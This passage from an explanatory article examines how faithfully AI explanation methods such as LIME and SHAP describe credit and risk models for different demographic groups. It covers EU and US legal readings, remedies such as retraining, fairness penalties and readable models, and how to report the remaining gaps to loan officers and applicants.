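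On the broad reading, meeting the legal minimum would already require a good deal of equality. Suppose a bank's explanations give the true main reasons to 95% of men and 80% of women. If an explanation with the wrong reasons is not "meaningful", the bank has violated the rights of one woman in five and one man in twenty. To comply, it would have to correct both groups' explanations, which would close the gap without any woman having to prove discrimination.

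The narrow reading fits the wording better, but the two readings differ less than they seem to. Both would prohibit false explanations. They differ on explanations that are all adequate but vary in detail, readability or the usefulness of the advice, and only discrimination law could address that variation.

In the EU, a claimant would argue that a neutral explanation method puts women at a particular disadvantage without good justification. A court would first have to accept that a worse explanation is a disadvantage in access to credit, separate from the rejection itself. EU directives prohibit discrimination based on sex and ethnic origin in services such as lending, but they cover age, religion and disability only in employment, so an older borrower would have to rely mainly on national law.

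US credit law offers a more direct way to challenge unequal explanations, because it prohibits discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction, and Regulation B defines that to include the information a lender provides. This rule would readily cover a lender that deliberately gave women vaguer reasons for its decisions. But differences between groups in how accurately explanations reflect a model are usually unintended, so a claim would depend on liability for unintended effects. That liability may be shrinking, since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove it from Regulation B.

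On either reading, someone has to find the gap, and an applicant who sees only her own explanation can't. A bank could look for it, and the Omnibus makes this easier because the new Article 4a allows developers and deployers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect bias that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. FPF points out that the article creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents that companies keep under the Act, but these may not show the fidelity of explanations by group if no company has to measure it.

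## Ways to reduce the gaps and what they cost

A bank that finds a fidelity gap can change its explanation method, retrain its model, or switch to a model that people can read directly. Researchers have tried all three, and some attempts narrowed a gap. But a gap can also narrow for a bad reason, such as the model now giving nearly everybody the same answer.

### Changing the explanation method

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to make LIME more even with Just Train Twice (JTT), a training method that needs no information about groups. This suits LIME, whose fictional people have no recorded sex or race if the model doesn't use those features. For each real person, JTT works as follows:

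1. Fit LIME's line to the fictional people in the usual way.
2. Turn the line's scores and the model's scores into yes-or-no decisions, and list the fictional people on whom they disagree.
3. Multiply the weights of the people on this list by a number λ.
4. Fit the line again.

If the first line gets 500 of 5,000 equally weighted fictional people wrong and λ is 9, those 500 together count as much in the second fit as the other 4,500. The researchers chose the settings that gave the worst-explained group the highest fidelity.

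For the neural networks, JTT narrowed the gaps in AUROC on three of the four datasets and made no difference on the fourth, the recidivism data. The logistic regressions already had small gaps. Overall fidelity did not change significantly. The evidence is modest, because only the improvement on Adult was significant, and at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. Gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. The AUROC results also don't show whether JTT narrowed Adult's 20.6-point gap in agreement.

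JTT can't correct every bad line either. If an applicant is far from the cut-off, the line and the model may agree on all the fictional people even though the line's slopes are wrong. The list in step 2 is then empty, so the second fit is the same as the first.

The researchers tried oversampling for decision-tree surrogates, copying random records from the smaller groups until every group had the same number in the tree's training data. This mostly failed to narrow the gaps. On the intensive-care data, it looked promising for the neural network, but the gap grew substantially for the logistic regression. One possible reason is that the smallest group doesn't always have the worst explanations. On Adult, men are the majority and mostly had the less faithful explanations, so adding copies of women's records makes the tree concentrate on the wrong group.

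Changing LIME's settings can close a gap without improving the explanations. When the researchers spread the fictional people very widely, fidelity rose to nearly 100% for everyone. LIME gives distant people little weight, so the line mainly had to match the model's output for the real person, and a line with the wrong slopes can do that.

*What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* proposes adding a fairness penalty to LIME's objective:

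ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π) + λ₁Ω(g) + λ₂ψ(f, g)

The new term ψ is the absolute difference between the model's parity gap and the explanation's, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the penalties. In the paper's example of the problem ψ is meant to solve, a model approves members of a minority if a feature is above 6 and members of the majority if it is above 5. LIME's explanation put the cut-off for everyone close to 5, which was roughly right for the majority but wrong for the minority. Adding ψ would push LIME towards explanations that account for group membership.

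However, the penalty is meant to make the surrogate report the model's parity gap correctly, which a surrogate can do even if its fidelity is much lower for one group. The paper tested the method on a neural network trained on COMPAS and calls the results promising, but it judged them by the same mismatch that the method penalises. It describes the proposal as a provocation to start a conversation.

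### Retraining the model

Mhasawade and colleagues point out that research on fairer explanations focuses on the output of explanation methods. If the gap comes from nonlinearity in the model or from differences between groups, retraining the model may narrow it more than adjusting that output.

Adversarial debiasing trains two networks against each other. For example, one predicts whether students will pass the bar exam, and the other predicts their race from the first network's output. The first network learns to predict exam results well while making race as hard as possible to infer from its predictions.

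Balagopalan and colleagues report that debiasing cut the tree surrogate's gap in agreement on the law-student data from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But they trained the original network with extra copies of the records of students who failed, and the debiased network without those copies. The table shows the mean gaps among racial groups in percentage points, and adds an ordinary network trained without the copies for a fairer comparison.

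| Network | Tree: agreement | Tree: AUROC | GAM: agreement | GAM: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with copies | 7.4 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary, without copies | 3.9 | 21.7 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Debiased, without copies | 0.8 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Leaving out the copies accounts for 3.5 points of the tree's 6.6-point improvement, which leaves 3.1 points for debiasing.

The debiased network was much worse at predicting who would pass, with an AUROC of 62.4% compared with 82.9% for the ordinary network with copies. Its accuracy was 91.8%, lower than the 95% it could have reached by predicting that everyone passes. It also still had a parity gap of 9 points. When the researchers reduced that gap to about 1 point, the network predicted that more than 99% of students would pass. A surrogate can imitate such a network almost perfectly for every group, but there is little to explain when nearly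 every student gets the same prediction.

Debiasing involved less of a trade-off on the intensive-care data. The agreement gap between the sexes fell from 2.0 to 1.6 points for the tree and from 2.2 to 1.0 points for the GAM, and the network's predictions did not get worse.

Other researchers have built explanation quality into training. In *Fairness and Explainability*, Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023) judged an explanation by how much accuracy fell when they hid the feature it ranked first. They penalised a network for representing the two groups differently, both with and without that feature. The gap between groups in the share of high-quality explanations was smaller than in an ordinary network on three of four datasets. But the gap in the average quality of those high-quality explanations was larger on three of four, mostly by less than a point. The results varied a lot between runs, so many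 of these changes may be due to chance.

On German Credit both gaps widened, one from 4.5 to 10.0 points and the other from 8.9 to 12.9. Yet the paper's overall score for that dataset more than doubled, mainly because the score also depends on how equal the decisions are, and the parity gap fell from 39.8 to 7.2 points. A bank that looked only at the overall score would not notice that the explanations had become less equal.

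### Targeting unequal stability

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, deal with explanations that are less stable for one group. Their measure, Group-level Explanation Stability Disparity, averages a person's SHAP and LIME values, adds noise to some features, replaces others with a neutral value and explains the altered case. If Δ is the average total change in the attributions, then

Stability = 1 / (1 + Δ)

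GESD = |average stability in group 0 − average stability in group 1|

If every man's attributions change by 0.25 and every woman's by 1, stability is 0.8 for men and 0.5 for women, and GESD is 0.3. With more than two groups, GESD is the variance of the groups' average stability.

A search procedure called FEU aims to reduce GESD by training many neural networks with different learning rates, training lengths and decision thresholds. It keeps the networks with the best compromises between accuracy, parity gap and GESD, and uses their settings to generate new ones. The table compares the result with a logistic regression trained on reweighted data, which is a standard way to make decisions more equal but doesn't take explanations into account.

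| Dataset | FEU: GESD | FEU: AUROC | Logistic regression: GESD | Logistic regression: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Portuguese grades | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Mathematics grades | 0.004 | 0.91 | 0.002 | 0.93 |
| Recidivism | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.93 |

The logistic regression did at least as well as FEU on GESD on all four datasets, although it was not optimised for GESD. FEU predicted better on three of them. FEU also had a lower GESD than an adversarially debiased network on all four, but the paper does not compare it with an ordinary network, so the benefit of the search itself is unknown.

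Popoola and Sheppard combine SHAP and LIME so that each can detect gaps that the other misses. On the recidivism data, this worked for FEU's network. For the logistic regression, LIME alone showed a significant difference between groups (p = 0.01) but the combination did not (p = 0.27), so averaging the two methods can also hide a gap. Like MESD, GESD misses explanations that are wrong in the same way every time.

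*MESD* (2026) uses the same kind of search for combined groups, such as older women. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) instead penalises a model during training if its explanations change with group membership among people with the same outcome. This could make the model treat the groups more alike, but it doesn't ensure that the explanations describe the model equally well for each group.

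*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* trained the language model RoBERTa to suppress information about the targeted group and to rely on the words that human annotators had marked. The trained model's explanations matched those words better than ordinary models' explanations did, and the gap between groups was smaller. These results concern the explanations' agreement with people, not their fidelity to the model.

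### How fairer decisions change the explanations

A bank or hospital may retrain its model to make its decisions more equal without thinking about the explanations. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, tested how such retraining affects SHAP rankings. They trained four kinds of model to predict urinary infections in small children, reoffending, and bleeding in heart patients. They then retrained each model under a constraint called equalized odds, which requires Black and non-Black people to have the same rate of correct detections and the same rate of false alarms.

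They compared the importance rankings before and after with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the change in a feature's rank and n is the number of features. The infection data have seven features, so if two neighbours in the ranking swap places, ρ is 0.96. That was the overall result for logistic regression. For the neural network, ρ was 0.61 overall, 0.57 for Black children and 0.75 for the others. A doctor who had learned what the old network relied on would have to learn it again, especially for Black children.

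The study also marks some rankings as significantly different, including a pair with a correlation of 0.93, but these marks mean little. They come from a test of whether the rankings are unrelated, and with seven features the test can fail to rule this out even for very similar rankings. Retraining a network without any constraint can also reorder its features, and the study doesn't make this comparison. The reordering isn't an error in itself, because an accurate explanation should change when the model does.

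With the constraint, the infection network detected only 1% of infections, down from 52%, which made it nearly useless. Detection rates were roughly equal for the two groups because both were close to zero.

### Instructions to language models

When a language model writes the explanation, a developer can change the prompt. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda tested two instructions on Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the models with the largest disparities in his study. The "blind" instruction was to ignore personal characteristics and reason only from objective facts. The "fairness" instruction was to give equally detailed and respectful explanations whatever the person's background.

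Both prompts reduced the average gap in his proxy for faithfulness by 78% to 95%. The proxy measures how much a text changes when the model has to justify the opposite decision (1 minus the similarity of the two texts). The average gap between the two people in a pair fell from 0.344 to about 0.02 for GPT-OSS 120B, and from 0.128 to between 0.02 and 0.03 for Qwen3 32B.

Veldanda warns that a smaller gap may only mean that the explanations have become equally generic. Suppose the scores are 0.50 for one person and 0.20 for the other, a gap of 0.30. If a prompt lowers them to 0.03 and 0.02, the gap almost disappears, but the model now gives nearly the same reasons whether it approves or rejects either person. The average scores, or ratings by human readers, would show whether this happened.

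The prompts did not significantly reduce differences in length, tone, hedging or vocabulary. The number of separate reasons became somewhat more equal, but only for GPT-OSS 120B. Veldanda suspects that these differences come from the models' training and that prompts can't remove them. But some may be random variation in wording, and there is no reason to expect a fairness instruction to remove that.

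Developers can also withhold the protected attributes, but this sometimes introduces new errors. Using a more accurate language model can narrow the gaps between groups because it makes fewer errors overall.

### Equal explanations or better ones for the worst-served group

Many of these remedies aim for a gap of zero. Balagopalan and colleagues warn that this may be the wrong target, because in research on fair predictions, attempts to equalise performance have tended to make it worse for everybody. They suggest it may be better to choose the explanation model with the highest fidelity for the worst-served group, which can be a different model from the one with the smallest gap.

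| Surrogate | Fidelity for men | Fidelity for women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (in use) | 92% | 72% | 20 points |
| B | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| C | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

A bank that wanted only to minimise the gap would choose B, which is worse than A for both sexes, whereas one that wanted to help the worst-served group would choose C.

When the researchers trained the law-student network on equal numbers of students from each racial group, LIME's mean gap in agreement fell from 12.2 to 6.7 points. But its overall fidelity in AUROC fell from 93.5% to 88.9%, and the largest gap between a group and that average rose from 9.8 to 11.5 points. AUROC for the worst-served group therefore fell from 83.7% to 77.4%.

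The case for equality is strongest when people compete. Suppose a fourth surrogate has a fidelity of 99% for men and 81% for women. It ranks above C under the worst-group rule, despite the 18-point gap. If the bank can fund only a fixed number of loans, and good explanations help officers spot creditworthy applicants whom the model rejected, women could lose loans to men because the explanations for men improved. Equality also matters to an auditor who uses a surrogate to estimate the model's parity gap, but in that case the average error must be equal across groups.

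For explanations of individual cases, the worst-group rule is usually the better guide, because it never selects a change that makes every group's explanations worse. But it needs enough data, because chance can make a small group look like the worst-served one.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin proposes avoiding unfaithful explanations by using interpretable models instead of black boxes for important decisions. A short list of rules or a small scoring table is its own explanation, so there is no fidelity gap. She argues that such models are often about as accurate as complex ones on tabular data with meaningful features.

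Several studies in this field support her on accuracy, although they were designed to test something else. In the audit by Balagopalan and colleagues, logistic regression had a higher AUROC than the neural network on three of the four datasets and was only 0.7 points lower on Adult. Anderson and Visweswaran found an AUROC of 0.82 for all four kinds of model on the recidivism data, and 0.77 or 0.78 on the infection data.

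Their bleeding data are an apparent exception that may result from how the data were prepared. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.74, and the complex models had at least 0.99. But the published scores imply that about half the test patients had a major bleed, when only 2.3% of all patients did. If the researchers multiplied the rare cases before they split the data, the test set may have included copies of patients used in training, which could have inflated the complex models' scores.

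To find out whether a simple model would be good enough, a bank should train one on real repayments and compare its errors with the black box's, separately for each group. A surrogate's fidelity, or how well it imitates the black box, doesn't show this. *Faithful to What?* (2025) trained a linear surrogate to imitate a neural network that predicted house prices. The surrogate's fidelity score was about 0.65 both on ordinary test data and in high-income areas, but it predicted actual prices much worse than the network on the ordinary data and better than the network in the high-income areas.

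There are good replies to Rudin's case. Simple models work poorly on images and free text, where a single pixel or word means little on its own. A company may keep even a simple model secret, so outsiders would still need post-hoc explanations. A simple model may also be hard to read in practice. The bleeding data have 210 features, and few doctors could follow a formula with 210 weights.

For equality, the main objection to replacing black boxes with readable models is that a readable model can still be wrong more often for one group. On the law-student data, the logistic regression's accuracy for the worst-served racial group was 29.0 points below its average, against 17.7 points for the neural network. Switching to the logistic regression would have removed the fidelity gap but left that group with a larger shortfall in accuracy. A readable model makes such problems easier to examine,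 but someone still has to measure them. Mixed systems, which use rules for some people and a black box for the rest, make access to explanations unequal again.

For decisions based on tabular data, such as loan approvals, it makes sense to try a simple, readable model first and to use a black box only if it predicts clearly better, including for the groups for which the simple model is least accurate.

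### What to tell users about the remaining gaps

Since no remedy works everywhere, Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that developers check fidelity for each group and tell users about the gaps that remain. A loan officer might get a table like this one (the figures are invented).

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 900 | 100 |
| Explanation agrees with model | 92% (90–94%) | 72% (63–81%) |
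| Agreement from always giving the group's most common answer | 60% | 70% |
| Approval rate according to the model | 60% | 30% |
| Approval rate according to the explanation | 60% | 38% |

The ranges in brackets show sampling uncertainty. The explanations for women are hardly better than assuming that the model rejects every woman (third row). They also make the model look more generous to women than it is (last two rows).

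A complete report would also contain:

- **Combined groups.** Results for groups such as older women, with a clear note where there are too few people to judge.
- **A test of the listed features.** Agreement can't reveal errors in a SHAP list, so the report needs a test that changes the features, with random lists for comparison.
- **Results near the cut-off.** Burger advises keeping the overall figure but adding fidelity for the case itself and for the regions that matter to the user. For a bank, these include applicants just above and just below the cut-off.
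- **Settings and date.** The number of features, the width of the neighbourhood and the reference point can all change the gap, and so can an update of the model.

The report should turn these figures into instructions. In this example, officers could check a woman's file themselves instead of using the explanations to decide whether the model is right about her. The bank should test the instructions on its officers, because information about a model's weaknesses doesn't reliably make people better at rejecting its wrong advice.

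Rejected applicants need to know what share of people in their group were told the model's real reasons, and what share would get the loan if they followed the bank's advice. These figures are more useful to them than an agreement rate.
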